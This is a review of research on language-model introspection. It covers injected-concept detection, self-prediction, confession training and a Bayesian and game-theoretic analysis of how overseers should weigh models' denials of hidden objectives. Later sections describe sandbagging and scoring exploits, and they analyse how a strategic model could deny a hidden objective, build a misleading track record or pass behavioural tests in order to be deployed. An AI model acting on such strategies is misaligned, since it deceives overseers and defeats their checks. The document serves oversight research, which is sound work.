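Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models notice when someone alters these numbers. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

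A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could start writing about the concept and then infer from its own text that something was odd. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A correct report therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7.

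Lindsey tested whether injections simply push a model towards "yes" by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". "Yes" answers did not increase. The prompt did affect the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one.

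The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B. Its base version, which had learned only to predict text, claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Training to refuse requests partly hides the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that drives refusals from the finished Gemma model, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also produced some false alarms.

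In those experiments, the injection was still active when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and asked about the injection after it had stopped. The model could detect it only from its stored activations for the first turn. With a plain question, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and to 0.8% without one.

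The table gives the rates in percent, with the likelihood ratios that follow from them:

| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, experiment explained | About 20 | 0 | At least about 7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, not explained | 42 | 20 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version | About 40 | 42.3 | About 1 | About 1 |
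| Gemma 3 27B, finished version | 10.8 | 0 | High, but unknown | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.61 |

The first row counts a hit only if the model also named the concept, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. In most rows, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". If a listener's prior probability of tampering is 0.1, a "yes" from Qwen with the document raises it to 0.85, while a "no" lowers it only to 0.06. With the plain question, a "yes" raises it only to 0.14.

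The rates depend on both the model and the prompt, and they do not carry over to other models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of untouched trials that a model answers correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The document raised Qwen 32B's score from about 50% to 70%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%.

In their controls, the injection moved answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, which rules out a general push towards "yes" on such questions. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved answers by up to 25.8 points. Some of the apparent detection could therefore be a response to uncertainty. But the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it almost always identified "programming" but never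 "cats" or "bread".

### What the reports respond to

A likelihood ratio depends on which alternative the claim is compared with. Lindsey compared injections with ordinary trials, so the models could have succeeded by noticing that something was unusual, whatever its cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials but frequently reported one on these. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. A report of an injection from one of these models is therefore evidence that something is unusual, but it is little evidence about whether the cause is altered activations or an unusual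 prompt.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used stricter controls and found no detection. Ferrara altered various internal parts of eight downloadable models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. The controls included unaltered runs, random changes meant to disrupt the output as much as the alterations did, and a copy of the model that saw only the visible text. The random changes matched the disruption as intended in only one of the eight models.

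Across 11,216 pairs of altered and untouched runs, the models' answers ranked the altered run higher with a probability of 0.5007, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A further test put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points, which is a stronger result than failing to find an advantage. The models had between 0.5 billion and 15 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the models that succeeded in the earlier experiments were larger, so the results need not conflict.

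Ferrara trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They distinguished altered from untouched runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was available for the models to report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes the same gap between what a model's activations contain and what it reports, for injected states that represent pain. According to the paper, such a state can change a model's behavior and remain readable from its activations, yet the model does not report it more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

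Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the step at which such information gets lost. Their prompt marked ten positions in a text, and the model had to name the one they had altered or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labeling the positions, the results in percent were:

| Model | Right position when one was altered | "None" when nothing was altered |
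|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 88 |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The models scored below that level when given random patterns of the same size as the concepts, so size alone does not explain their success. But the test used only the concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary run, and the results depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials where nothing had changed.

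Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads affect which position it reports. The researchers set the router heads to their values from an altered run and the gate heads to their normal values. The model then tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried information about where the change was.

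Locating a change may also be an easy task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The base version was right 89.6% of the time, and a linear probe was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe already reached 98.3% while the model's answers were at chance. Before any training, when the network's weights were still random, a probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

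This success seems to conflict with base models' failure to detect injections. One likely reason for the difference is that Rubin and colleagues did not offer "none" as an answer, so the model never had to report whether there was an injection, the task on which base models produce false alarms. Accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers changed, and it fell to 37.7% at a slightly later layer.

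### Ratings that disturb the state

Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state with a number, for instance when assessing its welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with linear probes in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes measured four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. In 100 conversations per model, they read each probe during the model's reply, asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, and read the probe again just before the model gave its rating.

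The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its score at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no internal state, shifted it as much. The rating mostly followed the state after the question. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. As the conversations went on, the probe's scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose.

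Asking a model to rate its state therefore breaks Delgrande's assumption that the world stays the same while reports arrive. Even when compared with probe readings taken afterwards, the ratings are not fully reliable, because the rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Still, when Martorell and Bianchi pushed the model's activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. So a rating can be causally linked to a model's internal state and still be a poor measure of the state that the question names.

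### Predicting their own behavior

A statement such as "I would refuse" is a prediction about how a model tends to behave across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions on nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The study included twelve model setups from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one evaluation, a user objects to a model's correct answer to an exam question. The researchers measured how often the model gave up the right answer in each exam subject, then asked it to predict those rates.

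They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the average correlations with a model's actual behavior:

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
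| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behavior and found a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of the others. Averaging the other models' measured behavior, without using any predictions, gave a correlation of 0.53.

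The predictions were highly repeatable, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.95 between separate halves of the answers. Asking a model again would therefore mostly produce the same error, just as repeated queries to the database with one wrong entry would. The models seem to have learned a stable picture of how AI assistants behave in general.

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, which tests harmful choices under pressure, every model denied that it would make such choices in any condition, and the predictions were on average 42 percentage points too low. If a model denies a harmful tendency whether or not it has one, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1.

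The share of measurable variation that was specific to a model ranged from about 4% to 97% across evaluations. Where that share is low, a weak correlation means little, because the models behave alike and there is little specific to predict. The share was highest on a test of whether agents follow a company's policy. On that test, the models' predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.11 with their behavior, even when they were given the test material. The result does not measure self-knowledge alone, because the models saw only the start of a long interaction. The larger models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably better than the smaller ones', although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

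### Knowledge and confidence

One of the nine evaluations measured how accurately a model answers questions in each of a range of exam subjects. When the models predicted their own accuracy from the subject's description alone, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual accuracy. The correlation was 0.43 when they were given the exact questions, and 0.40 when the researchers asked about AI agents in general. Other models' measured accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, because the models mostly find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the variation was specific to a model, so the test could hardly have revealed special self-knowledge even if the models had it.

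The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research comparing models' judgments about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

Singh and colleagues re-examined a test of whether models know which of their two conflicting beliefs will prevail. For example, a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt presents evidence for Rome. The original study measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the strengths into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from examples. For the learned belief, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so the model could have used the same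 clues without observing its own beliefs.

A model's confidence sometimes carries information that its answer leaves out, so a listener who records only the answer can miss evidence. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer when asked whether its computation had changed, but it was less confident after a real change. When an altered run was compared with an untouched one, the altered run had the lower confidence with a probability of 0.647. According to Ferrara, earlier studies also found that models can partly judge whether their answers are correct, and that their confidence matches their accuracy to varying degrees.

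### Past outputs

The evidence on whether models report their past actions accurately is thinner. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depends partly on earlier activations, not only on whether the word fits the conversation. The model had not chosen the word in either case, so the injection produced a false report by altering the evidence the model used.

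Models also leave out causes of their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers put hints in a prompt, the models used them but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these reports are introspective. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Their example is a model that writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The temperature affects the judgment through the sentence.

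In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could make this judgment by reading the sentence. They compare it to a patient learning of a fever by reading a thermometer. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) calls this advantage privileged access and explains that it separates reports based on hidden internal states from inferences based on public evidence.

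Song and colleagues tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after they were asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after they were asked for a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance or than that of other models that read the same sentence.

A causal link can make a report useful to a listener who has no other evidence. But if the listener has already read the sentence, a judgment based only on that sentence adds nothing, just as a copied report adds nothing to the original. With privileged access, the report's likelihood ratio still differs from 1 after the listener has taken the public evidence into account.

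Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence of such access in a narrow setting. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them. However, the first model struggled when the behavior involved long outputs, such as a story, and the training did not improve related skills. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their own results differ because a model predicting its response to one prompt can use the computation that would produce that response, while no single computation contains its average behavior across many situations.

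For a model's self-report to count as introspection, Lindsey requires that it be accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it. That influence must stay inside the model and not pass through text it has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not show this last condition directly. Singh and colleagues consider that condition decisive. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a limit would detect injections without representing its own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can itself be introspection if the report depends on that change, arises internally and is not a direct translation of it into words.

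A listener who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model needs only measured error rates. The mechanism that produces the reports matters more when the listener wants to apply those rates to a new kind of state that nobody can check. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description may reliably identify an internal state and still be false about what that state does.

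### Training models to report on themselves

Training can greatly improve reports on injected states. The models in Ferrara's main test performed at chance, but a model trained for this task correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched ones. The alterations were of the same general kind as in training, but in new directions. Macar and colleagues trained a single added pattern that raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to report injected concepts. In one example, the model correctly named "volcano", a concept that was not in its training data.

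Accurate reports can also appear without any training in self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise matters compared with its price. The model learned these only from examples of choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the preferences as numbers.

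After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its stated preferences and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Because the preferences were random, the model could not have used common sense to report them accurately. Atkinson and colleagues also found that models that reported accurately used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting, which they take as evidence that the reports and choices share a cause. The result did not extend to the smaller models in the same family, and it concerns preferences that the model applied for a character, which may differ from its own tendencies.

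Blandfort and Pawar got more limited results when they trained four models directly on records of the models' own behavior. The models' predictions improved for the kind of question in the training data but not broadly for other behavior. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they used to act. Checking those predictions against the old records would therefore overestimate how well they described the models' present behavior.

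To admit a fault, a model must be able to detect it and be inclined to disclose it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on examples of factual mistakes followed by honest admissions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way also admitted to hidden harmful aims, which the training did not cover. But the researchers had placed those aims in the prompt, along with strong instructions to keep them secret. The models therefore had to disobey instructions to confess, and the training may partly have weakened their tendency to follow instructions. *Spilling the Beans* also cautions that the method might work differently for aims acquired in training, and that it can reveal only aims the model can put into words.

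OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each main answer. It rewarded the confession's honesty separately from success at the task, so admitting misconduct did not reduce a model's task reward. *Split Personality Training* reports that this method missed few cases of misbehavior. How strong a confession is as evidence also depends on how often models confess falsely.

Both methods change the same parameters that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the behavior it describes, which avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar found, where that behavior shifted during training. The reporter can still be wrong about the main model, so it must be tested separately for misses and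 false confessions.

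## What the update rules imply for trusting a model's self-reports

Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to deploy a language model. She asks it whether it has a hidden objective, an aim it pursues without disclosing, and it answers no. If she accepts the answer as true, she revises by its content, as the success postulate requires. If she judges how confident the answer leaves her and uses that number as the input to her update, she is using Jeffrey's rule. If she estimates how often such a model would answer no with a hidden objective and how often without one, she is using likelihoods.

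### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 5% of models like this one have a hidden objective. A model that has one admits it 30% of the time, and a model without one says that it has one 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, each asked once:

| | Admits | Denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| No hidden objective | 19 | 931 | 950 |
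| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71, and lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to 35/966, or about 3.6%. A denial is weak evidence because most models with a hidden objective also deny having one. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the probability from 5% to 15/34, or about 44%. More than half of admissions are still false because hidden objectives are rare.

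Under the success postulate, one admission would make the overseer believe in a hidden objective that is more likely absent than present.

Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability as an input, so the result is only as reliable as the source of that number. A fluent denial might raise someone's confidence that a model has no hidden objective from 95% to 99%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.19, meaning that a model with a hidden objective is about 0.19 times as likely to give the denial as a model without one. If models without hidden objectives always deny having them, this ratio is right only if models with hidden objectives admit them about 81% of the time.

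The likelihood method fits a raw answer best because it separates the strength of the answer as evidence from the overseer's prior. But it needs two error rates for similar models asked in the same way. Jeffrey's rule is useful after the answer has been assessed, for example when an audit team has weighed it together with the overseer's background information and reports a well-calibrated probability of 20%. The overseer can adopt that figure and work out what it implies for other claims, such as whether the model's code is safe to run. AGM revision is useful once she decides to accept a claim and must give up the beliefs that conflict with it.

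### Ten denials

Suppose the overseer asks ten times and gets ten denials. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies the odds by 0.71 ten times, which lowers the probability to about 0.2%. If the model is repeating one fixed answer, the last nine denials add no information and the probability stays at 3.6%.

The 30% admission rate is compatible with both results, because every model with a hidden objective might admit it in 30% of conversations, or 30% of these models might always admit it and the rest never do. A researcher can find out which is true only by repeatedly questioning each of many models whose objectives are already known.

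Repeatability is how often a model gives the same answer, while accuracy is how often the answer is true. A model that always denies having a hidden objective gives perfectly repeatable answers, even if it has one. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested gave stable predictions that were barely related to their behavior.

Rewording the question doesn't necessarily help either. When Blandfort and Pawar tested models on harmful choices under pressure, the models kept denying everything even when offered anonymity or asked in the third person. A prompt that used slang and said that models do this all the time got informative answers from one model, whose answers had a correlation of about 0.47 with its behavior. The other models gave only flat denials or noise in response to the same prompt.

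### When a model vouches for itself

An overseer might ask the model how reliable its answers about itself are. Suppose 99% of reliable models and 95% of unreliable ones say "I am reliable." That answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, so it raises an even chance that the model is reliable to 51%. The opposite answer would be stronger evidence. If 1% of reliable models and 5% of unreliable ones call themselves unreliable, that answer lowers the same even chance to 17%.

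Accepting "I am reliable" also does more damage than accepting an ordinary falsehood, because the overseer would then use the claimed reliability to weigh every later answer. She needs an estimate of reliability based on checking answers against facts. Such checks sometimes show that a model's confidence is informative. In Ferrara's experiment, for two of eight models, the confidence attached to a report predicted better than chance whether the report was correct.

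Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to predict its own behavior accurately but acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. It bases trust in a system's judgment on insight gained through "direct checks or their track record", either of which can supply error rates.

### Training the answer or training the match

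Training can make a self-report worthless or very informative, depending on what the training rewards. If a developer trains every model to say that it has no hidden objective, models with and without one will give the same answer, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces this kind of effect for statements about consciousness in two families of small models with published training data and intermediate versions. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Those dialogues made the models speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, most of the trained self-description disappeared. Šekrst concludes that a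 trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation.

Expressions of doubt can come from training too. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that often answered questions about its experiences with phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". When Anthropic traced these replies to the training data, it often found material about the model's character and about uncertainty over whether models are conscious.

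*Spilling the Beans* instead rewarded answers that matched the facts when it trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. Before this training, the model never admitted to a hidden objective that its instructions told it to conceal. It presumably also denied having one when it had none, so its denials were no evidence that it lacked one. After the training, it gave false admissions in at most 1% of cases, and its overall score implies that it admitted roughly 97% of the hidden objectives. At those rates, a denial would lower a 5% probability of a hidden objective to about 0.2%, although the figures apply only to objectives written into the prompt.

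### Answers that depend on the listener

The error rates have been fixed so far, but a model whose objective favors a particular decision may choose its answer by predicting how the overseer will respond. Suppose the overseer deploys a model only if the probability that it has a hidden objective is below 4%. At the error rates in the worked example, a denial lowers this probability to 3.6%, so she deploys every model that denies having a hidden objective.

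If models with hidden objectives want to be deployed and know her rule, they will all deny having such objectives. Of 1,000 models, 981 now deny it, including all 50 that have a hidden objective. The probability that a model has one after a denial is therefore 5.1%, slightly higher than before she asked. She deploys all 50, compared with 35 when they answered as in the example. If she expects this, she will ignore denials.

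Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them carries no direct penalty and commits nobody. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information it can convey. In the standard version of their model, a sender knows a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and a listener chooses a response to match it. Here the number could be how risky a model is, and the response how tightly to restrict it. The sender prefers a response that is lower than the number by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers.

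In equilibrium, the sender can report only which of N ranges the number falls in. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the maximum N as the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

| Difference in preferred response, b | Most ranges the sender can report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the report is uninformative |

When b is 0.1, the two ranges meet at 0.7. The model reports "low risk" for any risk below that, and the listener should respond as if the risk were 0.35, the middle of the range. For any b, including zero, there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the reports and the model has no reason to make them informative.

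A good track record is weaker evidence of honesty when the model is strategic. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Sobel that a sender in a repeated interaction may be more honest to build credibility. If an honest model and a scheming one would both answer a hundred easily checked questions truthfully, those answers don't help the overseer tell them apart. The overseer learns something only from answers to questions on which a scheming model would have had something to gain by lying.

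Rewarding accurate forecasts has limits too. *The Confidence Game* reports that some guarantees of truthful reporting fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision or when the decision affects the outcome. For example, if a model warns that its code is dangerous and the overseer never runs it, nobody finds out whether the warning was correct.

Claims about ability have a further asymmetry, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves for the ability to tell two inputs apart. A suitable test will expose a model that claims this ability without having it, but no behavioral test can refute a false denial, because a model that has the ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, exploits the same asymmetry.

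It is hard to know how often current models answer strategically. Blandfort and Pawar first asked models in neutral terms about exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, then described the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points. One Gemini model's average prediction of how often it would do this fell from 75% to zero. The model might have been hiding a tendency, or it might have learned that assistants describe themselves as well behaved. The study could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Both would make the model's denial weak evidence, but only a strategic model would change its answer because the overseer changed her deployment rule.

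### What would make agreement informative

After one denial in the worked example, the overseer could ask again or use another method. Suppose a behavioral test flags 60% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of the others, and its errors are independent of the model's answers. If the model passes, the probability that it has a hidden objective falls from 3.6% to 1.6%. Suppose a classifier applied to the model's activations, also with independent errors, flags 70% of models with a hidden objective and 10% of the others. If the classifier doesn't flag the model either, the probability falls to 0.5%.

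The behavioral test may not be independent of the model's self-report, because a strategic model that recognizes the test may behave well for the same reason that it denied having a hidden objective. If 90% of models that conceal an objective also pass the test, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 3.6% to 3.4%. Activations are a useful second source because they are harder for a model to control than words, but a classifier that reads them also needs to be checked on cases with a known answer.

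Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes in two ways that did not use the model's self-ratings. They pushed a model's activations along each probe's direction and had another model judge which of two replies better expressed the state, such as happiness. The judge was right in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and state. They also told models to express a state as strongly as possible, for example by replying in the happiest way they could, and confirmed that the probe's score rose. Because the rating question shifted the scores, an overseer who wants to check a self-rating should read the activations before asking for it.

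Behavioral tests need the same care. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models on newly invented scenarios, the results correlated with behavior on the original tests at only 0.14 on average. On a test of harmful actions by autonomous agents, however, the scenario results correlated with behavior at 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

Researchers can train the behavior into a model to obtain cases with a known answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with hundreds of models, then trained one adapter that makes any of them describe what it has learned. They tested it on two sandbagging models from an earlier study in which ten detection methods had failed. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses described sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. One such response has a likelihood ratio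 of about 2.1 and would raise a 5% probability of sandbagging to about 10%. Since the 33.0% comes from only two models, many responses from one model should not count as independent evidence.

Shenoy and colleagues also compared the adapter with other methods by giving an automated investigator 56 models trained to hide a troubling behavior. The investigator identified the behavior in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. A run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

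Implanted behavior may also be easier to report than behavior that a model already had. The adapter correctly described two behaviors 22% and 26% of the time when researchers added the behavior after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the behavior was already in the model they trained the adapter on. An overseer who used the higher rates for an objective that arose in ordinary training would treat the lack of a report as stronger evidence against that objective than it is.

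### The case for real weight and the case for almost none

The case for giving weight to self-reports is strongest when developers train the reports to be honest. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare OpenAI's separate confession channel to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the informant keep the profits of the crime. They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Even if a lie would fool the judge half the time, a model does better to confess when the judge would verify an honest confession more than half the time.

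One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. Asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, but admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the main answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

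OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, which is the probability that the model misbehaves *and* doesn't confess. An overseer needs the share of misbehavior that the model doesn't confess, which is 4.4% divided by the rate of misbehavior. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

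Reports also seem better at revealing what a model did than why. On a sandbagging test, Barak and colleagues found that the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. Shenoy and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. The model admitted 16 of its 52 implanted behaviors with their adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the objective behind them. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

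*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues more generally for weighing a model's statements about its inner states as testimony. It proposes trusting them more if they predict behavior in ways that prompting alone can't explain, if internal states track them across contexts, or if models with different training make similar reports. It proposes trusting them less if they follow entirely from patterns in the training data or vary arbitrarily with small changes to the prompt. Agreement between models is the weakest of the three reasons for trust, since the models may all have learned the same general picture of AI assistants.

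The case for giving a model's self-reports almost no weight starts from two conditions that Šekrst takes from the philosophy of testimony. A statement must be about the model that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. None of the models Šekrst studied met both. Blandfort and Pawar's results also support giving little weight to self-reports about behavior. After they accounted for how other models behaved, a model's description of itself added no detectable information, and seeing the exact test questions added only a little. This comparison is the relevant one for an overseer who already has data on similar models.

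Šekrst's argument is most convincing for consciousness. To measure a likelihood ratio, researchers would need one group of models known to be conscious and another known not to be, and nobody can assemble those groups. But researchers can implant a hidden objective in a model, so they can at least estimate error rates for reports about it.

A model's statement can also be useful evidence without being testimony. Šekrst accepts that a model's statements reveal a good deal about its training data. Such clues may help an overseer look for a hidden objective even if the model has no access to its own aims.

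### Thresholds and the cost of error

Before asking the model anything, an overseer with the earlier acceptance threshold of 0.95 would already accept that it has no hidden objective, because that claim starts with a probability of exactly 0.95. Whether accepting it is good enough depends on what she plans to do. Suppose an investigation uses 1 unit of utility and always finds a hidden objective if there is one, while missing one loses L units. She should investigate whenever the probability of a hidden objective is above 1/L.

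| Cost of a miss, L | Investigate above | Without asking (5%) | After a denial (3.6%) | After an admission (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No | No | No |
| 10 | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| 25 | 4% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model's answer can affect the decision only if L, the loss from a miss, is between about 2.3 and 28. Above that range, the overseer should investigate even after a denial. A strategic model has the most reason to lie when L is in this range, because its answer can then change what the overseer does. Rates measured when nothing depended on the answer are therefore least reliable in the range where the overseer most wants to use them.

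Each response to an admission needs its own probability threshold. In the worked example, 19 of 34 admissions are false, so an admission justifies a limited investigation at a much lower probability than it justifies scrapping the model. Harsh treatment could also teach later models not to admit anything, which would lower the 30% admission rate that makes the question worth asking.

If a miss would be 100 times as bad as an investigation, the overseer can safely skip the investigation only if the probability is below 1%. Five independent denials would lower it enough, but repeating one fixed answer would not, no matter how many times the model gave it. A denial followed by clean results on both the behavioral test and the activation classifier would lower the probability to 0.5%, if the model had not recognized the test.
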